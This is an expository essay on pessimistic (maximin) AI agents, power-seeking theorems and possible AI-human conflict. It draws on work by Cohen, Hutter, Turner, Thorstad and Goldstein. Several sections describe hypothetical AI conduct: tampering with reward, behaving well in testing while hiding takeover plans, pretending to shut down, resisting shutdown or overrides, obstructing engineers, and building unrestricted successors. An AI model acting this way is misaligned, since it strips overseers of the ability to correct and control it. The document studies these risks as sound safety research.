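A corollary addresses the fear that a pessimist will seize control. Under $\mu_E$, the agent gets no reward after an unprecedented event, however much power the event has given it. With at least the probability that the theorem guarantees, causing such an event therefore does not help the agent reach its goal, which is the usual reason to expect an agent to seize things. The farmer on the river built a dam because the dam did not fail in any model in her set. If nobody had ever built a dam, this agent's set would probably include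 a model in which building one ruins her.

### Tampering with reward

In the earlier example of the keyboard in Oxford, the agent can't learn from experience whether its reward depends on the keyboard or on its operators' satisfaction. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute the idea that people were satisfied by the act of sending the reward.

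A reward-maximising agent might behave well for years even if it believed the keyboard model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent would expect people to shut it down if they discovered its tampering, so it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. Good behaviour during testing would then be weak evidence that the agent was safe.

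The satisfaction model deters the pessimist from seizing the keyboard, and keeping that model in the set takes much less pessimism than the theorem requires. The model is an ordinary, plausible hypothesis, and if the agent gives it a probability of 12 percent, a $\beta$ of 0.9 is enough. Cohen makes the same point and adds that the agent must have seen enough demonstrations for all its leading models to predict the effects of normal actions fairly accurately. Otherwise, pleasing the operators might have a terrible worst case too.

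In a later post, *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen suggests a way to approximate this with machine learning. An "Adversary" learns a model that must fit past data almost as well as the best available model but otherwise predicts the lowest rewards it can. The agent then trains inside that model. If the training data shows people always punishing tampering, the Adversary can choose a model in which even successful tampering brings punishment. The agent can try new kinds of tampering and find that none of them increases its reward, even if the most likely model predicts that the tampering would go undetected.

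### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof needs a model set that contains $\mu_E$, so Cohen and Hutter include every model that a program can compute within some limit on time and memory. The guarantee covers only events that a program can recognise within a related limit. It would not apply to an agent with a handful of hand-written models.

Zero must also be the lowest reward that any model allows. If a model in the set predicted a reward of −1 a day while the reservoir was full, the learner could prefer to empty it and receive zero forever. The assumption that actual rewards always stay above some positive number is less important because, according to Cohen, only the results about performance would fail without it.

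Whenever every plan has a worst case of zero, the plans tie, and Cohen and Hutter's agent breaks ties arbitrarily. It needs the mentor to take over in these cases, because it could otherwise empty the reservoir as easily as leave it full.

A mentor may also take over too late. The theorem covers only the action that immediately completes an event, but the agent can start something that finishes weeks later. Suppose its usual plan earns 0.5 a day and it discounts each day by a factor of 0.9. Another plan earns 0.55 a day but weakens a gate, which will give way after 30 days and empty the reservoir. Even if all reward then stops, the agent values the second plan at 0.527 and the first at 0.5, because it discounts rewards after a month so heavily. When the gate is about to fail, every plan has a worst case of zero and the engineer takes over. The reservoir then empties while she is in charge,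 which does not violate the theorem.

Cohen points out that the theorem can also cover the event of "taking an action that eventually causes the event". But a program may need far more computation to recognise that a gate will fail next month than to recognise an empty reservoir, so the theorem may cover the empty reservoir but not the future gate failure.

### More of a familiar thing

An example from Cohen and Hutter shows how much an agent can change without doing anything new. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time, and an observer is certain to eventually become 99 percent confident that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor had made every choice, the observer would probably never have become that confident.

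Convincing the observer is itself an unprecedented event, so a very pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that completes it. The event is still certain to happen, so the mentor must usually complete it. The agent chooses heads until the evidence is close to the threshold, and eventually one of the mentor's coin tosses pushes the evidence past it.

Stockpiling can work the same way. If the engineer sometimes stored extra water before a dry month, the agent has a precedent and may store extra water every month. The theorem limits how much it stores only where reaching a certain amount would be a new event. "The reservoir holds more than a million tonnes" is simple to describe, so if that has never happened, the agent will probably stop short of it. A threshold of 1,048,219 tonnes takes longer to describe, so the corresponding model starts with a lower probability and may not be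 in the set. The theorem therefore limits hoarding mainly at round numbers, and each limit disappears once the engineer has exceeded it.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) calculated how such protection fades with repetition. Their agent is simpler than the one from 2020. It maximises expected value under a prior that allows rewards as low as $-L$, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If $L$ is 1,000, a chance of about 0.2 percent that all future rewards will be −1,000 is enough to bring in the mentor.

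If the agent itself causes an event $E$ on the $n$th occasion that it happens, then

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) \;>\; L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. When the right side is 100, the first nine occurrences have to come from a mentor's actions. From the tenth onwards, the formula no longer restricts the agent. A mentor who buys up a competitor once has not given the agent permission to do the same, but a mentor who does it every year eventually will.

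Protection against more complex events is expensive. Each extra bit in an event's shortest description means doubling $L$. That also doubles Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on how often the agent should expect to hand over control for safety,

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prior of $2^{-100}$ on the true model, the limit is about 6.9 million steps. The actual number may be far lower.

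### Stopping change that comes from outside

An agent may gain by preventing a new event even if it gains nothing by causing one, because under $\mu_E$ reward stops after the event no matter who caused it.

Suppose engineers plan to install a new kind of turbine at the reservoir in ten days, which they can do only while the water is low. The agent has often kept the water high before. Doing so now would keep the engineers out but reduce its reward from 0.5 to 0.45 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the choice looks like this:

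| Model | Let the engineers in | Keep the water high |
|---|---|---|
| The turbine is harmless | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Reward stops once the turbine is in place | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Reward stops if the agent keeps the engineers out | 0.5 | 0 |

With only the first two models in its set, the maximin agent keeps the water high. An expected-value agent that gives the second model a 1 percent probability values letting the engineers in at 0.498, so it lets them in. Pessimism has therefore caused the agent to obstruct the engineers, through actions that are each familiar. The mentor might not find out for some time. If she would let the engineers in and the agent is nearly sure the turbine is harmless, $X$ exceeds $Y$ by only 0.05, so with the same random number as before the agent defers to her on just 2.5 percent of days.

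Nobody has ever used the water level to keep engineers out, so doing that would also be unprecedented, and in the third model it ends all reward. If the agent's set includes this model, keeping the water high has a worst case of zero, and the agent lets the engineers in instead. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether its set contains the third model as well as the second, which a higher $\beta$ makes more likely.

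When the set contains many such models, a plan's worst-case value is roughly the reward it earns before the first new event, so the agent prefers plans that delay that event. When nothing else is about to cause a new event, the agent can usually do this by continuing as before. When something else is, the agent may have to intervene to delay the event, and the theorem rules out the intervention only if it is recognisably new. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a similar incentive, because any new event lowers its expected value, whoever causes it.

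Neither agent has a comparable reason to resist its mentor, because both plan as if they will never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older proposal for an AI that plans as if its off-button did nothing. Such an AI might learn that its operators will scrap it if it ignores the button. It would then have a reason to pretend to shut down when they press it, and to seek enough power to stop pretending. They expect their design to be more robust, because the handover depends on the agent's estimate of its prospects instead of an outside signal. But they warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

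### When waiting is unprecedented

Sometimes the agent can't put off a new event. The first severe drought in the reservoir's history will arrive whether the agent opens the gates, closes them or does nothing. Every plan then has a worst case of zero, so the mentor takes over. If reward stays above zero once the drought has begun, that refutes the model that predicted ruin, and the agent can resume.

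Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that in any environment the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. So however long an agent has been running, some fairly simple event has yet to happen. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

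Yet Cohen and Hutter proved that their agent meets the all-zero condition only finitely many times. Both results can hold only if the unavoidable new events eventually become so complex that the agent's set leaves out the models that predict ruin after them. At a fixed $\beta$, the agent becomes independent of its mentor partly because it stops being cautious about the new events that occur.

In *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen accepts that an agent can't act if the Adversary has a plausible account of how every action ends badly, but calls this a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one. That is reasonable for an agent that writes reports. An agent controlling a reservoir during a flood, or a car near a wall, can cause a catastrophe by failing to act. Cohen also suggests limiting pessimism to particular questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and staying neutral about the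 rest. This would reduce the problem, but the designers would have to choose which dangers matter, a choice the original theorem doesn't require.

### Learning when to ask for help

New situations can also undo a common safeguard for language models. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for straying too far from a second model that imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors showed that an ideal imitator must assign some probability to simple behaviour in a new situation, even if no human would behave that way. A reward-seeking agent could wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to a simple, harmful plan with little penalty. In their experiment, a language model played a teacher who earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies scored as neutral.

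They propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This learner keeps several leading models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model expects her to open a gate with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.3. The learner opens it with probability 0.3 and leaves it closed with probability 0.5. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks her to choose. It defers to her more often in unfamiliar situations, where its models disagree, whereas the reward-seeking agent in the previous example has more freedom there.

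In a simulated travel agency, this learner chose restaurants for three fussy clients and started with about half a million possible models of its human colleague. It asked her for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The learner had no reward to maximise, so it had no incentive to prevent changes.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on a similar restriction, because the true environment and the mentor's policy must both be among the candidates it starts with. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead assumes that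 an agent can apply what it has learned to similar situations. Its agent asks for help when nothing in its experience is similar enough, and gradually becomes self-sufficient while performing nearly as well as the mentor.

Neither the 2020 agent nor its 2026 successor is practical to run in a complex environment, and a safe version might achieve little. Cohen wrote in 2020 that an agent pessimistic enough to be trusted might never become much better than a human. Commenting on Cohen's account, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that a method that ignores what people value could both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may avoid new achievements beyond its mentors' abilities for the same reason it avoids disasters.

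## Power-seeking theorems with the worst case in place of the average

Cohen and Hutter's learner has no reason to seize unprecedented power, because at least one of its models predicts that all reward will stop afterwards. Most arguments about power-seeking AI concern agents that maximise expected value, and imply that such an agent would want power with almost any goal. Some of these arguments also apply to maximin agents, while others lead to the opposite conclusion.

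In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would want many of the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of this idea, now called instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that some intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These goals include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and gathering resources. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are ways of having more power, meaning more influence over what happens.

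### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim for Markov decision processes, with a goal represented as a reward for each state. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

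Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with goal $R$ can collect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of the two rewards.

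The power-seeking theorems rely mainly on counting goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of the six possible orders make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best. The same count holds for any three different values, so most orders favour staying alive.

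The general theorem applies when one part of an environment contains a copy of every long-run outcome available in another part, plus others. Most rearrangements of any reward function then make the larger part at least as good as the smaller one for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. Shutdown is typically a single state with no exit, so most goals favour avoiding it.

The theorem shows where such agents tend to end up but not how they get there, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. They conjecture but don't prove that the agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

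### Who steers at the hub

Suppose an agent can go through a door to a single outcome or down a corridor to a hub, from which three other outcomes are possible. Each of the four outcomes has a value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent knows these values, and the random draw represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's goal. The hub's value depends on who chooses among its three outcomes.

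| Who steers at the hub | Average value of the hub | How often the hub beats the single outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 3/4 | 3 times in 4 |
| Chance | 1/2 | 2 times in 4 |
| Nature | 1/4 | 1 time in 4 |

The single outcome is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose among the hub's outcomes therefore usually prefers the hub, as Turner and colleagues' theorem implies. If the agent can't choose but knows that the hub's outcomes are equally likely, the hub is worth no more on average than the single outcome. A maximin agent that can't choose and has no idea what determines the outcome values the hub at its worst outcome, so it usually avoids the hub.

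But a maximin agent that is already at the hub gains more from control than an expected-value agent that thinks the outcomes equally likely. Control raises the hub's average value from 1/4 to 3/4 for the maximin agent, and from 1/2 to 3/4 for the expected-value agent. With $n$ outcomes, the maximin agent gains $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is always twice the expected-value agent's gain.

Control is worth less to both agents if they can still go back and take the single outcome. The maximin agent's average gain drops from 0.50 to 0.25, and the expected-value agent's from 0.25 to 0.16. A safe alternative had the same effect on the farmer who could store water instead of building a dam.

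To prefer the hub, the pessimist must also trust its controls. If the controls might fail up to 20 percent of the time, leaving the choice to nature, the hub is worth 0.65 on average. If they might fail more than half the time, the hub is worth less than the single outcome. If the pessimist can't rule out that they never work, gaining control is worth nothing.

The same reasoning complicates the result about shutdown. If an agent cares only about its own state, shutdown is just one more outcome with a known value, and a pessimist that distrusts its control over its own future will often prefer it. But many goals concern the outside world, which carries on after the agent is switched off. Tarsney points out that an agent that stays on can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed, by doing nothing. For a pessimist with a goal of this kind, shutdown leaves all three outcomes at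 the hub to nature and is worth 1/4. Staying on is worth at least as much, and 3/4 if the agent can steer, so this pessimist may resist shutdown.

### Do the theorems cover maximin?

Turner and Tadepalli extended the counting argument to agents that don't choose the best option. They require the agent to be retargetable, which depends on the settings that determine its choices, such as its utility function. Whenever those settings lead the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of them must lead it to the larger set. They show that this is true of agents that settle for anything good enough, agents that pick the best of a few random options, and even agents that pick the worst option. It isn't true of an agent that does the same thing regardless of its settings.

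Maximin isn't among the rules they list. Their general theorem doesn't cover maximin either, because the theorem assumes that each option has a single expected utility, whereas a maximin agent considers each option's expected utility under every model.

The basic counting argument needs only retargetability, so it still applies to the hub. When the agent steers with certainty, nothing is ambiguous, maximin is ordinary maximisation, and the theorem holds. When nature steers, the argument gives the opposite result, because the agent prefers the hub only if the single outcome is the worst of the four. Swapping the single outcome's value with that of any outcome at the hub puts the worst value at the hub, so the agent takes the single outcome. For each arrangement of values that favours the hub, three others therefore favour the single outcome.

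Turner and Tadepalli's result about agents that pick the worst option helps explain this reversal. Such agents also tend to choose from the larger set, because it usually contains the worst outcome. A pessimist plans as if nature chose this way, so it does better with a small set when it has to leave the choice to nature.

When chance decides which outcome follows the hub, how often the hub is better depends on the goal. If the four values are 10, 2, 1 and 0, the hub is better in three quarters of the arrangements, because it usually includes a chance of getting the 10. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 0, it is better in only one quarter, because it usually includes a chance of getting the 0.

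Turner and Tadepalli also expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. Their example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An early algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, so changing its rewards can't send it anywhere else. A later one, Go-Explore, explores well enough that changing its rewards probably could send it to other rooms. A pessimistic learner that avoids anything new would be more like DQN in this respect, unless a mentor had already shown it the other rooms.

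### An agent that can't be sure it has finished

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an agent might not stop even if its goal is modest. He imagines an AI that has to make a million paperclips. Its instruments show that it has made them, but it can never be completely certain. If it has no other use for its resources, it will keep using them to reduce the tiny remaining chance that it has failed.

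Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Each recount lowers the payoff by 0.0002. If there is a shortfall, a recount has a 90 percent chance of revealing it, and the AI can then correct it. An expected-value AI that puts the chance of a shortfall at 0.1 percent recounts once, because a second recount would be worth only about 0.00009. A maximin AI that can't rule out a 10 percent chance of a shortfall recounts three times.

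The maximin AI may never stop recounting if it can't rule out any probability of a shortfall, up to and including certainty. At the start, its best fixed plan is to recount four times. But after four recounts that find no shortfall, it still can't rule out that one is certain, because each recount could have missed it. It then plans four more, and so on. Here pessimism makes Bostrom's problem worse, since the expected-value AI stops as soon as another recount isn't worth doing.

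The problem disappears if the AI also can't rule out an instrument fault that would hide a shortfall from every recount. Recounting then doesn't improve its worst case, so it stops at once to save resources. But if it could build a second factory that was certain to succeed, it would give up almost all the value of its goal to do so.

A pessimist can also stop by dropping improbable models, as Cohen and Hutter's learner does. Suppose it initially gives a shortfall a probability of 10 percent and keeps its most probable models until their total probability exceeds 99.9 percent. After three clean recounts, the probability of a shortfall is about 0.01 percent, so the shortfall model leaves the set. The AI then has no reason to recount again, even if recounts use no resources. In that case, an expected-value AI would continue forever. A more pessimistic learner, with the threshold of 0.999999995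 from the reservoir example, would need eight clean recounts.

### Power as robustness

Turner and colleagues measure power by keeping the world fixed and varying the agent's goal. Levinstein and Rushing call this goal-agnostic power and think it is mainly useful to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants. To measure what they call robust power, they keep the agent's goal fixed and vary the world. The traveller with money for a taxi had this kind of power.

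In the extreme case, they write, robust power means that an agent gets what it wants "come what may". That is close to what a maximin agent aims for:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_R\,\max_\pi V_R(\pi)}_{\text{goal-agnostic power}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu \in M} V(\pi,\nu)}_{\text{guaranteed value for one goal}}$$

Levinstein and Rushing acknowledge that some agents with distant goals won't seek robustness, because a fragile plan with a small chance of enormous success may be worth more on average. A maximin agent that can't rule out the plan's failure wouldn't choose it. So the prediction that an agent will seek robust power is more reliable for maximin agents than for the expected-value agents people usually have in mind.

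The agent won't necessarily take things from people. In one of Levinstein and Rushing's examples, an AI's goal is to calculate the digits of π. The most efficient method might be to turn the universe into computers, but rival AIs, alien civilisations or cosmic events could interfere. A more robust plan might be to spread hardy, π-calculating microorganisms throughout the galaxy. To secure its supply of computer chips, the AI might protect an economy that can design and produce them, instead of seizing the factories.

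Supporting the economy would suit people well, but filling a galaxy with engineered organisms is as drastic as anything in the power-seeking literature. A robust agent picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, so if it doubts human institutions, it might not rely on them.

### From incentive to action

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems prove much less than the case for catastrophic risk requires. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The third claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

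This objection applies to a maximin agent too, since maximin concerns beliefs and doesn't restrict what the agent cares about. But pessimism changes how much its scruples restrain it. Suppose somebody counts the harm of robbing a bank as a loss of 5, and the money would protect her from a misfortune she counts as a loss of 8. If she maximises expected value and thinks the misfortune 10 percent likely, the protection is worth 0.8, so she doesn't rob the bank. If she follows maximin and can't rule out that the misfortune is certain, the protection is worth 8, so she robs it. But if she also can't rule out that the robbery will end in somebody's death, which she counts as a loss of 1,000, she doesn't rob it.

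Thorstad describes five weaknesses in the theorems:

- They often prove something other than the claim at issue, for example that agents keep their options open.
- They model an agent clever enough to defeat humanity with methods too simple for human thought.
- They assume almost nothing about what designers will do.
- Some of the threats they identify have simple technical fixes.
- They leave out moral understanding and motivation.

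The third weakness is at least as serious for a maximin agent, because designers influence its model set as well as its goal. Counting all rearrangements of the rewards equally doesn't show whether designers will include a model in which the agent's interventions fail. Including one might be a fix of the kind Thorstad has in mind. Turner's dissertation proposes another fix, penalising an agent for changing its ability to carry out a range of unrelated tasks. This penalty led to cautious behaviour in simple simulated worlds, even when the researchers chose the unrelated tasks at random.

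An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and its AI moves resources from regions it doesn't care about to regions where they are more useful. A maximin AI would do the same only if it could rule out that taking a region's resources would lead to a worse outcome, such as a counterattack.

### Gallow's three tendencies

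According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that if one assumes little about an AI's designers, the only tendencies that remain are for the AI to preserve its options, preserve its goals and leave less of the future to chance. Even these are only biases towards certain choices.

Pessimism strengthens one of the tendencies Gallow describes, leaving less to chance, because control of the hub is worth twice as much to a pessimist. It may weaken another, preserving options, because a pessimist may see little value in waiting, as Miao and Wang's investor did. A pessimist may therefore give up its options to secure a fixed outcome.

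Gallow also objects that it can be true by definition that agents want power. If power just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that even simple definitions have consequences, because an agent that values power will sometimes take risks to get it.

Suppose the agent at the hub can try to seize the controls but gets 0 if it fails. On average, an expected-value agent tries if the chance of failure is below 1/3, because it compares a possible 3/4 with the 1/2 it already expects. A maximin agent compares 3/4 with 1/4, so it tries only if it can be sure the chance of failure is below 2/3. If its best guess is 5 percent but it can't rule out 70 percent, it doesn't try.

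### When more power can't be ranked

Tarsney's results concern expected-utility maximisers with random goals. Under one definition, a position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other does and more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Part of this carries over to maximin, because extra plans can't lower the best worst case unless having them adds new dangers to the agent's model set.

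Tarsney also derives a general incentive to gather free information, a result closely related to Good's theorem. This incentive doesn't hold in general for maximin agents, since they may accept a loss to avoid information, like the one who wanted to silence the witness.

Real choices usually involve gaining some abilities and losing others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two abilities in a case with ten possible outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25 percent and leave the other nine equally likely. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first ability, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second.

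Maximin doesn't remove the disagreement. In the table below, a liked outcome is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. In the rows where nature decides, nature can divide the probability the agent doesn't control among the remaining outcomes in any way.

| Agent's goal | Who decides the rest | Rule out one outcome | Raise one to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | Chance | 1 | 0.92 |
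| Avoid one bad outcome | Nature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Reach one good outcome | Chance | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Reach one good outcome | Nature | 0 | 0.25 |

The two goals still favour different abilities, so Tarsney's objection applies to pessimists too. But each agent now cares more about getting the ability that suits its goal. For the agent with one outcome to avoid, the advantage of ruling out that outcome grows from 0.08 to 0.75.

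Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an AI has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive to an expected-utility maximiser, unless the agent already has good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get power. But near-absolute power guarantees a maximin agent nothing if it can't rule out complete failure, even if its best guess is that its control would work 99.9 percent of the time. Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky. They would predict even less about a pessimistic agent that also feared a failed attempt.

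### The debate in 2026

In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad turns to the informal argument that AI will be dangerous because its goals won't match ours. He grants that some mismatch is likely, but a system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned and doesn't threaten humanity. He also thinks known failures are too small or too simple to support the conclusion. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake.

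Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would act like the AI in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused for the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand the objection, but weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do, because, as Turner points out in his dissertation, an AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it.

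A maximin agent would reject Russell's plan, even if it didn't share human morals, if it had a safer way to look for a cure and couldn't rule out a reading of its instructions under which harming patients counts as failure. The same kind of doubt restrained the agent that could seize the keyboard in Oxford.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence by treating people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. It derives the direction of the AI's incentive from premises about persistence, without assuming any distribution over goals, and so avoids part of Gallow's criticism. But it concedes his point that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the AI will do.

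How much an AI would give up to prevent an override depends partly on its decision rule. Suppose an override would lower an AI's utility by 1, and its best guess at the chance of an override is 2 percent. An expected-value AI would give up at most 0.02 units of utility to make an override impossible, while a maximin AI that can't rule out a chance as high as 30 percent would give up as much as 0.3. If the maximin AI also can't rule out that resisting would raise the chance of an override to 50 percent, it wouldn't resist even if resisting required no sacrifice.

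## When the feared adversary is another agent

Unlike a river, people, governments and perhaps AI systems can retaliate against precautions. The farmer who built a dam above her neighbour's intake assumed that he would put up with it, but the dam also gives her control of his water, and he might sue her, sabotage the dam or build his own further upstream.

### The security dilemma

States have no government above them to keep the peace, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma that results, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. A country that buys tanks to defend its border could also use them to invade its neighbour. The neighbour can't be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys its own, and both countries end up poorer and no safer.

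John Mearsheimer drew a more drastic conclusion from the same uncertainty. States can't be certain of one another's intentions, those intentions may change, and a mistake could be fatal. He therefore argues that a great power should gain as much power as it can and ideally dominate its region, even if it is content with what it has. This view, called offensive realism, amounts to a worst-case argument for seeking control.

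In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Brooks criticised the worst-case reasoning behind neorealism, the wider school to which Mearsheimer and Kenneth Waltz belong. He pointed out that although anarchy makes war possible, a state deciding how much to spend on its army should also consider how probable war is. Neorealists reply that war can destroy a state, that nobody can read intentions with certainty, and that a state can rely only on its own defences. Brooks answered that a rational state could accept all this and still not plan for the worst. In his view, neorealism's explanations depend mostly on the worst-case assumption, which rests on an unstated belief that states are highly fearful.

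Brooks described a rival school, postclassical realism, in which states accept some military danger if the economic gain is large enough. His examples include Britain in the mid-1930s and Ukraine in the 1990s. Germany was bombing Britain by 1940, and Russia has since invaded Ukraine, but these outcomes don't show that the original estimates of the danger were unreasonable. Brooks left open which school describes states better.

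Defensive realists object to Mearsheimer on different grounds. They argue that arming and expanding frighten other states into becoming the threat that the policy was supposed to guard against. Suppose an attack would cost a state 50 if it is unarmed and 20 if it is armed, and arming costs 5. An expected-value state that puts the chance of attack at 5 percent stays unarmed, because it expects to lose 2.5 unarmed and at least 6 armed. The choice of a maximin state depends on what it can't rule out:

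| Highest chance of attack it can't rule out | Worst expected loss, unarmed | Worst expected loss, armed | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, whatever it does | 10 | 9 | Arm |
| 20 percent if unarmed, 40 percent if armed | 10 | 13 | Stay unarmed |
| 100 percent, whatever it does | 50 | 25 | Arm |

The second row is the defensive realists' case, in which a pessimist that takes the risk of provocation seriously holds back. Their argument fails in the third row, because a state that already can't rule out that an attack is certain has nothing to lose by making one more likely. The risk of provocation would deter that state from arming only if arming made the attack itself worse, for example by prompting the neighbour to strike before the arms arrive.

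### Two pessimists facing each other

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory of war to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human abilities. The table shows his payoffs for one side in a war that each side could fight without restraint or keep limited. The other side's payoffs mirror these.

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side holds back |
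|---|---|---|
| Fight a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0.4 |

Total war guarantees at least 0.1 and holding back guarantees nothing, so a maximin agent fights a total war. Two maximin agents therefore get 0.1 each, when they could have had 0.4 each by holding back, and each sees the other behave as it feared. An expected-value agent holds back if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do so. A maximin agent also holds back if it can rule out a likelihood below, say, 60 percent that the other side will.

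People have sometimes ruled out the worst outcomes by converging on obvious limits, such as a coastline or the non-use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein worries that an AI without cities, civilians or territory would share few such limits with humanity, so neither side could count on the other's restraint.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's. Under current law the AI is property, and the owner has strong reason to shut it down or reprogram it, which gives the AI reason to resist. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. Planning for the worst case makes no difference in this game, because an agent that maximizes expected value would attack too.

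Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. But courts can enforce small trades, and they argue that the prospect of many such trades would make peace worth far more than victory.

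That argument works better on an expected-value agent than on a maximin one. Suppose trade raises the payoff from mutual restraint in the table from 0.4 to 4. An expected-value agent then holds back if it thinks there is even a 3 percent chance that the other side will too. The maximin agent still fights, because holding back could leave it with nothing. It would hold back if it could keep 0.15 even when attacked. Jervis likewise thought the security dilemma was milder where defence is easier than attack.

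### Fighting before the other side grows stronger

War destroys resources that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some division that both prefer to fighting. In Goldstein's version of this standard model, two sides with equal chances of victory fight over resources worth 1, and the war destroys a fifth of them. Each side can therefore expect 0.4 from war, so any peaceful division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both.

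Peace is easier to reach when both sides are pessimistic about their chances of winning a war. If neither side can rule out that its own chance of victory is only 30 percent, each values war at 0.24, and both would accept any division that gives each side between 0.24 and 0.76. If both are confident of a 70 percent chance, each values war at 0.56, and no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks overconfidence is a real danger in a conflict with AI, because AI abilities are hard to measure and many people may not take an AI seriously as an opponent.

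Pessimism about whether the other side will keep its promises has the opposite effect, particularly when one side is getting stronger. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power quickly, so humanity might want to fight early. Israel had a similar motive when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

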